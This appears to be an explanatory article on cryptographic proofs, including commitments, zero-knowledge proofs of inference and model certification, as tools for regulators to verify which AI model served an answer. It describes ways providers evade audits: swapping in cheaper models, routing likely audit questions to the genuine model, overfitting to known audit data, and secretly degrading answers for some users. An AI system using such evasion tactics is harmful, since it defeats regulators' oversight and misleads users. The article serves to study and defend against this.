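# Cryptographic verification of AI systems as a basis for enforcing regulation

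## What problem would cryptographic proof solve for an AI regulator?

Cryptographic verification of an AI system uses mathematical protocols to prove a fact about the system to someone who cannot look inside it. The fact might be which model produced an answer, what score a model got on a test, or what data a company used to train it. The company that makes the claim also produces the proof and is called the prover. The regulator, auditor or customer who checks the proof is called the verifier. Regulators have reason to be interested because they can check a company's claim without taking its word for it or seeing its model and data.

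Any scheme that tests AI models before release relies on some version of the rule that a company may serve the public only the model the regulator has approved, since a good test result for one model is no evidence about another. At the end of 2026, a regulator has no dependable way to check whether a company is following this rule.

### What a regulator can see

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which the company loads onto its own servers. The public sends text to those servers and gets text back. A regulator sees the same text, plus whatever documents the company supplies.

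California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, works this way. The law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies report, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026). New York goes further. *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that a state research center will check the companies' work itself. That should produce better evidence about the copy of a model that the state tests, but it will not by itself show whether the public gets the same copy.

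The model a company releases has already differed from the one that was tested, in a case where nobody broke a rule. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model and announced scores of 76 and 88 percent, depending on how much computing the model could use. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the public version was a different model, which allowed ARC Prize to warn its readers.

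In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed, in the document that accompanied its Claude Fable 5 model, that it would weaken the model's answers to people it detected developing frontier language models, in a way "not visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and that it later decided to make the restriction visible. Forethought, a research group, writes in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that the possible methods included rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, and adding a small set of extra weights. It points out that a company could aim such a change at one political party or one individual, and that outsiders would find it very hard to notice.

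The Fable case also shows a gap in the wording of the approved-model rule. A company could comply by loading exactly the approved weights and still alter the answers through hidden instructions or add-ons. To close this gap, the rule has to define "the model" as everything that shapes the answer.

A regulator could try to detect a swapped model by studying its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on open models. A common way for providers to save money is to serve a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight with less precision. The researchers trained text classifiers to separate the outputs of four models from those of their quantized copies, and the classifiers scored between 48 and 52 percent, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told unrelated models apart about 98 percent of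 the time, so this method can detect crude swaps but not subtle ones. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family name at best. The paper also explains that a dishonest provider could evade detection by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognizing likely audit questions and sending those to the genuine one. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to each word do better, but the provider decides whether to expose those probabilities.

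Newer tests narrow the problem without removing it. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies rare substitution as both hard to detect and economically relevant, since it saves the provider money while leaving most answers unchanged. A test must also tolerate differences in how honest providers run the same model. *API-TAIL* is designed to flag an honest provider at most one time in ten, which may be good enough for a customer choosing a supplier but is weak grounds for a penalty. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) needs a trusted reference copy of the model. A regulator can run its own copy of an open model, but the natural source for a copy of a closed model is the company under suspicion.

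The direct remedy is to make companies hand over their weights and logs. American banks already do some of this. Under SR 11-7, the supervisory guidance on the models banks use, they send examiners validation reports and, fairly often, the weights and validation data. *ZK-SR117* (2026) objects that every examiner or outside validator who handles the weights is another possible source of leaks. For the most capable AI models, a leak could be far worse than a commercial loss. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and it withheld the model from the public because of how it could help attackers. A regulator that held copies of such models would become an obvious target for thieves. Even with the copies, it would still have to find out what the company's servers were running.

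Auditors also have secrets to protect. A company that sees the test questions in advance can prepare for them, and some questions, such as those about weapons, may be classified. A workable scheme may therefore have to protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's.

### The tools

A **commitment** works like a sealed bid. A builder who submits a price in a sealed envelope has fixed the price without disclosing it, and cannot lower it after hearing a rival's. The digital version is a short string computed from a file and some random digits. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that nobody can later make it match a different file. Hiding requires the random digits because, without them, anyone who suspected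 a company of reselling a particular public model could compute that model's string and compare. A commitment keeps the model secret and fixes which model is under discussion, and the parties need to trust only that a mathematical problem is hard to solve. It gives no evidence of correct behavior, since a company can commit to the approved model and then run a different one.

A **zero-knowledge proof** can supply that evidence. Suppose a color-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball and doubts that their colors differ. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same color, the prover could only guess, and would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers therefore convince her that the colors differ, but she doesn't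 learn which ball is red.

Such a proof must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability, however the prover behaves. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines this last property by requiring that the verifier be able to produce a convincing imitation of the whole conversation without the prover. The color-blind verifier can do this because she already knows whether she swapped the balls. The definition also covers a verifier who cheats. She might slip in a ball from home and learn its color from the prover's answer, and a zero-knowledge protocol has to block such tricks. The company and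 the regulator therefore do not need to trust each other to behave honestly.

In the original setting, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, the verifier has to trust only the randomness of her own coin tosses. Modern systems usually replace the conversation between prover and verifier with a short file that anyone can check. For many of these systems, soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power, and some need a trusted party to generate public data at the start. Within those limits, a zero-knowledge proof gives both secrecy and correctness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example: a borrower proves to a lender that, according to her bank's records, her credit score is over 700, without disclosing anything else in the report. The proof covers the computation and the source of the data but not the data's accuracy, so it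 would still pass if the bank had the score wrong.

**Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and the "fully" homomorphic kind allows any computation. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry compares it to a jeweler who distrusts her workers. She locks gold and diamonds in a transparent box with built-in gloves, which the workers use to assemble a ring, and only she has the key. An auditor could similarly encrypt secret test questions, have the company run its model on them without being able to read them, and decrypt the answers. Encryption would keep the questions secret, but unlike the jeweler, who can inspect the finished ring, the auditor could not tell from the answers whether the company had used the approved model.

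In **secure multi-party computation**, several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. For example, a group of colleagues can find their average salary without revealing what each of them earns. Each splits her salary into random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to every other colleague. Everyone then announces the sum of the parts she holds, and these sums add up to the total payroll, which gives them the average. Allen and colleagues give the example of hospitals that train a model together while each keeps its patient records private. Participants must trust that not too many of the others will pool what they hold, and the limit depends on the protocol. The result is correct if everyone follows the steps or if the protocol adds checks against those who do not. The ordinary form of the protocol leaves no proof that an outside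 regulator could examine afterwards.

**Hardware attestation** relies on a protected chip. Most phones have a sealed-off area that guards the owner's face template even from the rest of the phone's software. Server chips now offer something similar, and can also sign a statement about which program is running inside. This statement gives a regulator evidence of correctness while the company keeps its weights secret. Allen and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with eight billion weights. However, the regulator must trust the chip's manufacturer, who could in principle issue false statements. It must also trust anyone who can physically reach the machine, because these chips resist software attacks much better than physical ones. In AI regulation, that may well be the company under supervision or the owner of the data center it rents.

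Zero-knowledge proofs are not the obvious choice everywhere because they take so much computation to make. This is usually measured by the proving overhead, which is the computation needed to make a proof divided by the computation needed to run the model alone. Historically, the overhead has been many orders of magnitude.

### From a proof to an enforced rule

Because a valid proof does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything, a regulator needs four things to enforce a rule with it: a legal duty to supply the proof, a predicate (the rule written as a computation that returns yes or no), a proof about a committed system, and a consequence if the proof is missing.

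*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurer with a private model that approves or denies claims. This example fits the approved-model rule well.

1. The insurer publishes a commitment to the model.
2. It proves to an auditor, in zero knowledge, that the committed model satisfies a predicate, such as a minimum accuracy on the auditor's data. This is model certification.
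3. The auditor signs the commitment, which now identifies the approved model.
4. With every later decision the insurer sends the customer a proof of inference: a proof that the committed model computed this decision from this customer's claim.

The commitment *c*, the customer's input *x* and the decision *y* are public. The insurer keeps secret the model *M* and the random digits *r* used in the commitment. In the fourth step, the insurer proves that it has some *M* and *r* for which *c* = Commit(*M*; *r*) and *y* = *M*(*x*). The customer never sees *M*, but an insurer that computed the decision with a different model could not produce the proof. Besides proofs of certification and inference, there is a third family, proofs of training, which show that a committed model came from a declared training procedure or that the procedure had a stated property. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*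 (2026) mentions, for instance, proofs that a company added noise, as promised, to protect the people in its training data.

Each link, including the legal duty, can fail while the others hold. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Toronto, expects companies to adopt such proofs voluntarily because the public will demand guarantees and go elsewhere without them. This is plausible when the customer is the person at risk, but less so when the harm falls on people who never chose the supplier, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Protecting them requires a legal duty.

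Most of the difficulty is in choosing the predicate. "This answer came from the model behind commitment *c*" can be expressed exactly as a computation, but "this model is safe" cannot, so a regulator has to substitute something measurable. Luck and colleagues show that such a substitute can be badly misleading. A provider that knew the audit data before committing to its model could build one that scored over 99 percent on the audit and under 30 percent on fresh samples of the same kind. The attack left the cryptography intact, so the proof was valid, but it proved a score that the auditor should not have relied on.

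The word "only" is the weak spot in the approved-model rule, because a proof of inference covers a single answer and shows nothing about answers that arrive without one. The law would have to require a proof for every answer, or at least for any answer an inspector later selects, and treat a missing proof as a breach. The commitment would also have to cover the hidden instructions and add-ons of the Fable case, as well as the weights.

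In ordinary enforcement, a regulator has to discover a violation and then establish it. The chance of doing both, called the detection probability, limits how far any penalty deters. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes a company that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Mandatory proof targets such a company, because it cannot prove a false claim of compliance and the regulator can see that the proof is missing. This works only if the regulator knows that the system exists and is willing to act on a missing proof. The regulator would not notice missing proofs for a model served through an undeclared channel, and it may be unwilling to act if that means cutting off a service that millions of people use.

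### Where the idea came from

The cryptography is much older than the AI systems. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff presented zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, using a looser notion of proof that allows a very small chance of error. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon showed, under a standard assumption, that every statement with a certificate a computer can check efficiently has a zero-knowledge proof. This result applies to neural networks because the weights and random digits can serve as the certificate, and checking it means running the model. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested homomorphic encryption in 1978 but could not find a secure scheme, and Gentry built the first fully homomorphic one in 2009.

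The regulatory half of the idea took shape in 2020 with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), in which 59 researchers from universities, AI companies and policy institutes catalogued ways to check developers' promises. Companies had adopted ethics principles that were not binding, so the researchers called for verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. This standard was looser than mathematical proof, and their list included outside audits and secure hardware as well as privacy-preserving computation. They acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification without oversight agencies would not make developers behave responsibly.

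Shavit then described rules on training in terms of a prover and a verifier, both for governments supervising their own companies and for countries checking one another. In Shavit's design, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, the developer keeps a record of the training run, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots match the record. Shavit rejected cryptographic proofs for this purpose because they were too inefficient for large training runs. Two years later, Balan and colleagues still knew of no system that linked proofs all the way from raw data to the answer served to a user.

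By 2026 the field was large enough to hold its own meetings. In *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that it hosted in May with the Center for AI Safety. The Kang lab at the University of Illinois, which works on making proofs of inference faster, reported there that the gap between proving and running a model had been closing over two years. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab want to prove how much computing a training run used. OpenMined builds audits that keep the developer's model and the auditor's questions private. RAND and Harvard researchers study how to log a model's answers and recompute a sample of them. In Canada, Papernot works with the legal scholar Lisa Austin and the cryptographer Xiao Wang on proofs of regulatory compliance, while *KNOX*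 (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses protected hardware to build a sandbox where regulators can watch a model's actions before its release without seeing its weights.

Companies have also begun to pursue cryptographic proof. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie each output to a specific set of weights. The same technique would help Anthropic by exposing an insider who tampered with a deployed model. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical. But *Beyond Training*, a survey of governance tools from September 2026, found that none of the four vendors it studied offers zero-knowledge proofs of inference as a product. It rates the method as still requiring research and development, with the cost of generating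 proofs as the obstacle at frontier scale.

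## How can a company prove which model produced an answer?

The way proofs of inference work makes them require too much computation for commercial products. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes lists of numbers through dozens of layers, and each layer mostly multiplies those numbers by weights and adds up the products. A regulator without the weights cannot repeat this calculation, but can use a proof of inference to check it by testing some equations at random points. Any error in the calculation would make the equations fail at nearly every point, so a random point will almost certainly reveal it.

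### From a model to equations

The company first commits to the model's weights. When a prompt arrives, it runs the model and records every intermediate value, producing a record that cryptographers call the witness. The company must then prove that each recorded number follows correctly from earlier ones, that the record begins with the prompt and ends with the answer, and that the weights match the commitment.

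The equations use a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, numbers wrap around after 100, so 60 + 60 = 19. This arithmetic is exact, and because the field is finite, the verifier can pick an element at random with an equal chance of getting each one. Wrapping around would make a model's results wrong, so a real system needs a prime larger than the sums the model produces. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives the size of a field element as about 256 bits in some systems and 31 to 64 bits in newer ones. Models usually run on floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation, so the company first has to quantize the model by converting its numbers to integers.

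### Checking a long sum

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. If a layer handles 4,096 numbers per token, one entry may be a sum of 4,096 products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so 4,096 terms take 12 rounds.

A sum of four terms can show how it works. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy*, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 7 over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The claim is true, since the four values are 0, 0, 2 and 5. The verifier wants to check the claim without adding up the values.

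1. The prover sums over *y* only and sends the result, *s*₁(*x*) = *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = 7*x*. The verifier checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 0 + 7 = 7. She then picks a random challenge, 3, and computes *s*₁(3) = 21.
2. The prover now has to show that *g*(3, 0) + *g*(3, 1) = 21. It sends *s*₂(*y*) = *g*(3, *y*) = 6 + 9*y*. The verifier checks that *s*₂(0) + *s*₂(1) = 6 + 15 = 21, picks the challenge 5, and computes *s*₂(5) = 51.
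3. The verifier works out *g*(3, 5) for herself. It is 6 + 45 = 51, so she accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 8. Sending 7*x* would then fail the first check, so the prover sends 8*x* instead. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, here at zero, so the challenge 3 gives 24 instead of the true value, 21. The prover now has a new false claim to defend. It might continue with 6 + 12*y*, whose values at zero and one add up to 24. The challenge 5 turns this into 66. The verifier computes the true value, 51, and rejects the claim.

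The prover goes undetected only if a challenge lands where the false line meets the true one. The chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round, or just under 2 percent over the two rounds. In general, with *n* rounds, polynomials of degree at most *d* and a field of *p* elements, a false total goes undetected with probability at most *nd*/*p*. For the sum of 4,096 products, *n* is 12 and *d* is 2, so if the verifier draws her challenges from a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, the probability is below one in 10³⁷.

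All of this depends on the prover sending each polynomial before it learns the challenge. To produce a proof as a single file, without exchanging messages with the verifier, the prover computes each challenge by hashing everything in the proof so far. A dishonest prover can then retry in private as often as it likes. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success, it would succeed after about fifty attempts on average, which is why real systems need such large numbers.

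To check a whole matrix product, the verifier takes a random combination of all its entries and runs a single sumcheck on the result. One wrong entry would almost certainly change the combination. Many systems chain these checks, starting from the answer and reducing a claim about each layer's output to a claim about the layer before it, until they reach the prompt.

In the last step of the example, the verifier could compute *g*(3, 5) because she knew *g*. With a real model, that value depends on secret weights and intermediate values, so the prover has to open the commitments, which means stating the value at the random point and proving that it is consistent with the committed data. In a hash-based commitment, the prover first expands the data with an error-correcting code, so that changing one weight changes a large part of the encoded version, and then hashes the result into a tree.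 The verifier can then catch a change by checking a few random positions. Zero-knowledge versions also mask the prover's messages with random numbers, because a polynomial like 7*x* would otherwise reveal something about the weights.

### Functions that are not sums

Some operations in a model are awkward to write as sums and products, such as rounding and the exponentials in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. For these, the parties agree on a table of correct input and output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

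Suppose a model uses a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A small table of inputs and outputs might hold the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). If the model applied the function to 2, −1 and 2, the prover declares that it used the first row once and the last row twice. The verifier picks a random number *r*, and a formula turns each pair into a single number *t*. The sum of 1/(*r* − *t*) over the pairs used must then equal the same sum over the table, with each row counted as often as declared. If the prover had turned −1 into 1, it would have used the pair (−1, 1), which is not in the table, and the totals would differ for almost every *r*. Sumcheck can verify both totals, since they are also sums.

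### Why proving is slow

AI chips are fast because they have units built to multiply matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A single multiplication in a 256-bit field takes many smaller operations, and until very recently proof systems left the chips' matrix units idle. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it on the same machine, depending on the length of the prompt. With the longer prompt, 44 percent of the proving time was spent recomputing the model in field arithmetic, before the proof itself began.

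The other burden is the witness, which includes the intermediate values the model computes. Ordinary software discards these values once the next layer has used them, but a prover must keep or recompute all of them, commit to most and open the commitments later. For a model with only 270 million parameters, one prover needed 60 gigabytes of main memory for a 64-token prompt and 260 gigabytes for a 1,024-token prompt. The weights are easier to handle because they never change. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that a prover for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) spent about 11.5 seconds opening the weights whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time spent opening the intermediate values rose from 6 seconds to 55.

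Better engineering does not reliably make a prover faster. The same researchers made four changes to an existing prover that should have sped it up. Two saved time, but the other two added almost as much, so the total fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, the prototype it had promised, which its Frontier Red Team developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduces the prototype, suggests uses from consumer products to internal security, as well as checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

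The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks one of them for each token, alongside a shared expert that always runs. About 17 billion parameters are therefore used to process any one token. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains that FlashProve proves only the work of the experts that ran, and also proves that the router chose correctly, without revealing its choice. The work of proving therefore grows with the 17 billion active parameters, not the full 400 billion. The weights take up 232 gigabytes, but the single Nvidia H100 chip the team used has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the software keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and feeds them to the chip in pieces.

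Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes. One commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A busy service would reach that number quickly, and the regulator would want assurance that each new commitment is to the same approved weights. The verifier downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, then an 18.78-megabyte proof for each request. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so a powerful machine saves the verifier little time.

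FlashProve reportedly proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 processor cores when it handles 24 requests together, which takes about 223 seconds. A single request takes 58 seconds, or about 17 tokens per second. Batching is faster per token because the requests share part of the work of checking the weights. Batches of 64 reach 123 tokens per second, but *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that they are unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards, according to the project's guide.

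The figure of 110 also counts every token in a 1,024-token window, and in the main test each proof covered only one token of the reply. It showed that the committed model gave the first token after the prompt the highest score. When the team then checked every token of the reply, they measured no extra proving time, which makes sense because one pass over the finished text yields the model's scores at every position. Counting only reply tokens, 孙 gives the speed as about 39 per second. This lower figure is more useful to a customer who wants to know how fast a provider could prove its answers.

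To measure the overhead, the team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Proving a batch took about 72 times as much chip time as vLLM needed to read the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The ratio to the total chip time for a long reply is probably lower, because models write token by token, which uses chips less efficiently than reading text in one pass. Even so, a provider that proved every answer would need dozens of proving chips for each chip serving customers. No mass-market service could afford that, but proving a random one in a thousand answers would add less than a tenth to the computing bill.

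The limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words for the prompt and reply together, may be the more serious obstacle. Many uses that worry regulators, such as an agent working through a large codebase, involve far more text.

FlashProve also generates its proofs after the answer is sent, on separate hardware, so users do not have to wait. If an intruder has tampered with the server, the user may receive a malicious reply before anyone notices, and the company cannot take back leaked information. The delay matters less to a regulator looking for evidence of a violation than to a user who acted on the reply.

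Anthropic also proposes some less obvious uses. Before releasing software, a company could prove that a named model had spent at least a million tokens examining a change and found no vulnerability. If a rule reserved certain chips for serving models, a company could use proofs of inference to account for its computing time. According to 孙, such proofs show that the inference took place but cannot rule out that the company was also training another model. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

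### Can the checker be wrong?

A sound protocol is of little use if the program that implements it has a bug. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found such a bug in the refactored code it used for zkLLM, a well-known prover. The code did not tie the weight values to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone had changed the weights. A regulator that relied on this program could not have told which model had run.

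FlashProve's developers tried to rule out such errors with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so they wrote a faster one in C++ for everyday use. Both gave the same result on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ version matches the Lean one, but an attacker would look for a case that the tests missed.

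Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system, and that the team does not promise they match. In *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, 杨 (2026) reports that Lean code makes up about 95 percent of the repository, close to 400 megabytes, and credits Anthropic's Claude model with much of the work on the project. Lean checks the steps, so nobody has to read all of that code, but someone still has to read the theorems and confirm that they express what a regulator needs.

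None of the prover has been formally verified. This is a bigger problem for the company than for the regulator. A faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could fail to produce proofs or produce ones that leak information about the weights.

### FlashProve and its rivals

zkLLM, published in 2024, showed that proofs could reach models of 13 billion parameters, though a single pass over 2,048 tokens took more than 13 minutes. zkGPT worked on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Both prove one pass through the model, so proving a long reply could mean repeating much of the work for each new token. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, avoid the repetition by proving a whole generated reply at once. Attestable published figures in August 2026 for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters.

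| System | Model | Reported speed, in tokens per second | Hardware | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | about 2.5 | one A100 | under 200 kB |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | about 1.5 | processor only | not given |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | about 1.4 | processor only | 13 to 18 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | one H100 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | 110 in batches, 17 singly | one H100 | 18.78 MB |

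Every row except FlashProve's comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which warns against ranking such figures. The systems differ in hardware, security level, field, quantization and input length. Attestable's numbers come from a company blog post and cover one request at a time. For single requests, Attestable is about three times as fast as FlashProve, even though its model has more active parameters. But the two companies may not count tokens in the same way, and only FlashProve has published machine-checked proofs of its protocol. Proof size depends mostly on the type of commitment used. In one controlled comparison, hash-based commitments made proofs about seven times larger than elliptic-curve commitments did, but cut proving time by about a third.

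Repeated measurements can also differ substantially from published ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* ran zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated a time of about 25 minutes for the full model, nearly twice the published time for a model almost double the size. DeepProve came closer to its published speed, at 57 tokens per minute compared with 64.

Some press accounts credit FlashProve with a speed-up of around 5,500 times. The figure seems to come from a comparison with VerInf, an earlier open-source system. VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove a 1,000-token pass through the same Maverick model and 17.7 hours to check the proof. It ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine, while FlashProve ran on a data-center chip with 24 requests in a batch, so an unknown share of the speed-up is due to the hardware.

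Comparing FlashProve with zkLLM gives a fairer measure of progress, because the models they prove are similar in size (17 billion active parameters and 13 billion parameters). FlashProve proves about forty times as many tokens per second, partly because it uses a newer chip and batching. If proving became more efficient by the same factor again, it would take only two or three times as much computing as serving. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". That seems reasonable for short exchanges, though nobody has yet published such a proof.

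### Is the proved model the one that answered?

For its test, FlashProve converted a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights into an integer model, and its proofs apply to that model. The vLLM service in the comparison ran an 8-bit floating-point version, and the two versions will sometimes choose different tokens. An honest provider that served one version and proved the other would therefore be unable to prove some of its own answers.

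Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt even when told always to choose the most likely token. A regulator who checks answers by rerunning the model could tolerate some mismatches, but a dishonest provider could then use a different model for some answers without exceeding the limit.

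The cleaner solution is for the company to serve the integer model itself, so that the proof and the answer come from the same arithmetic. The regulator would have to run its safety tests on that version too. The loss in quality is uncertain. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites evidence that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models, but this does not establish the same for large ones.

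FlashProve's main test confirmed that a token had the highest score, but chat services usually draw at random from the more likely tokens. A proof for such a service would also require the provider to fix the source of its random numbers in advance. Otherwise the provider could generate many replies, pick the one it liked and prove that the approved model had produced it.

Even an exact proof does not show that an answer required a large model. A company can keep the advertised architecture and number of parameters but choose weights that make most of the calculation redundant. The proof would still pass, even though a much smaller model would give the same answers. This does little harm under an approved-model rule, because the regulator has tested those same weights, but it would matter to a customer who pays for a large model.

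The commitment also has to cover the provider's hidden instructions, which is harder. FlashProve's verifier needs both the input and the output, but a user of a commercial service knows only her own message, not the text the provider puts before it. To keep that text secret, the provider would have to prove that the model received the committed instructions together with the user's message. The regulator would have to approve the instructions again whenever the provider changed even one word.

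## Can a proof show that a model passed a safety test?

A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced an answer, but that model may still be dangerous. A regulator also needs to know how the model performed on a safety test. Model certification treats the test as a long series of inferences. The provider proves that the committed model gave the answers and that those answers earn a passing score.

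Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to comply with at most 5 percent of requests for help with fraud. After the provider commits to a model, the auditor draws fraud requests at random. The provider runs the model on every request and proves that at most 5 percent of the answers comply, as judged by an agreed grading rule. As with the insurer's model, the auditor then signs the commitment, and proofs of inference show that later answers come from the committed model.

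Let fail(*a*) be 1 if an answer *a* breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The model *M* passes a test of *n* requests if the average of fail(*M*(*x*)) over the requests *x* is at most 0.05. This is the predicate to be proved, and the auditor need not learn anything else about *M*.

### What researchers have built

Most published certification systems date from before 2025 and handle models that are tiny by today's standards. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes software that converts a model into equations, proves its output for every item in a test set, and bundles the proofs with a fingerprint of the weights. The language model in the paper had 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key.

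Anyone who opens such a bundle can read the model's outputs. A competitor could train a copy on them, but an examiner could also check things the provider chose not to report, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on women. The provider can add another proof that reveals only the final score. This keeps the outputs secret but prevents the examiner from running those additional checks, so a regulator should decide in advance which form it will accept.

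Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) describe a system called ZkAudit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The provider commits to its training data as well as its weights, and the auditor can request any computation on the two, not just a score. They tested ZkAudit on a small image classifier and a small recommender system. To check whether the recommender was suppressing a particular item, they compared its rank with those of randomly sampled items. Estimating the item's rank to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and $0.42 in computing costs, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 samples and $10.59. An audit that compared two full training runs cost $8,456. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it does not protect against someone manipulating the training data beforehand.

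Much of the early work was about fairness, partly because a regulator can write some versions of it as a formula. Demographic parity, for example, requires a lender to approve about the same share of applicants from two groups. Confidential-PROFITT, from 2022, proves that a decision tree meets fairness bounds on the provider's own training data. Luck and colleagues point out that the method relies on the provider to commit to its real data, so a dishonest lender could choose data that make its tree look fair.

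*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies each decision separately. For example, a loan applicant learns that the decision would have been the same if her race or sex had been different, even if her other details had also differed by up to a stated amount. This method needs no test set, but the provider must generate a proof for every customer and cannot offer any assurance before the model is in use.

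*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) postpones most of the proving until after the customer has her answer. When a lender decides on a loan application, both sides sign the exchange and the customer sends the auditor a fingerprint of it. This takes about a quarter of a second. Later, the lender commits to all its recorded decisions and proves that the approval rates for two groups differ by less than the legal limit. It then proves that the certified model produced each decision in a random sample, and that the records match the customers' fingerprints.

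If a lender cheats to shift the measured gap by ε, and the auditor samples *k* decisions from each group, the auditor catches the cheating with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵏ. With 3,800 decisions from each group, the chance of escaping detection is at most about five in a billion for a lender that hides one percentage point of unfairness, and almost 1 percent for one that hides a quarter of a point. The guarantee assumes that the lender does not invent customers or collude with real ones.

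A regulator could use the same method to check that a chatbot's answers come from its certified model, without demanding a proof of every answer. The method would catch a provider that often used another model, but could miss one that switched models for only one customer. South and colleagues therefore suggest that customers should also be able to challenge a suspicious answer, with the loser perhaps paying for the proof.

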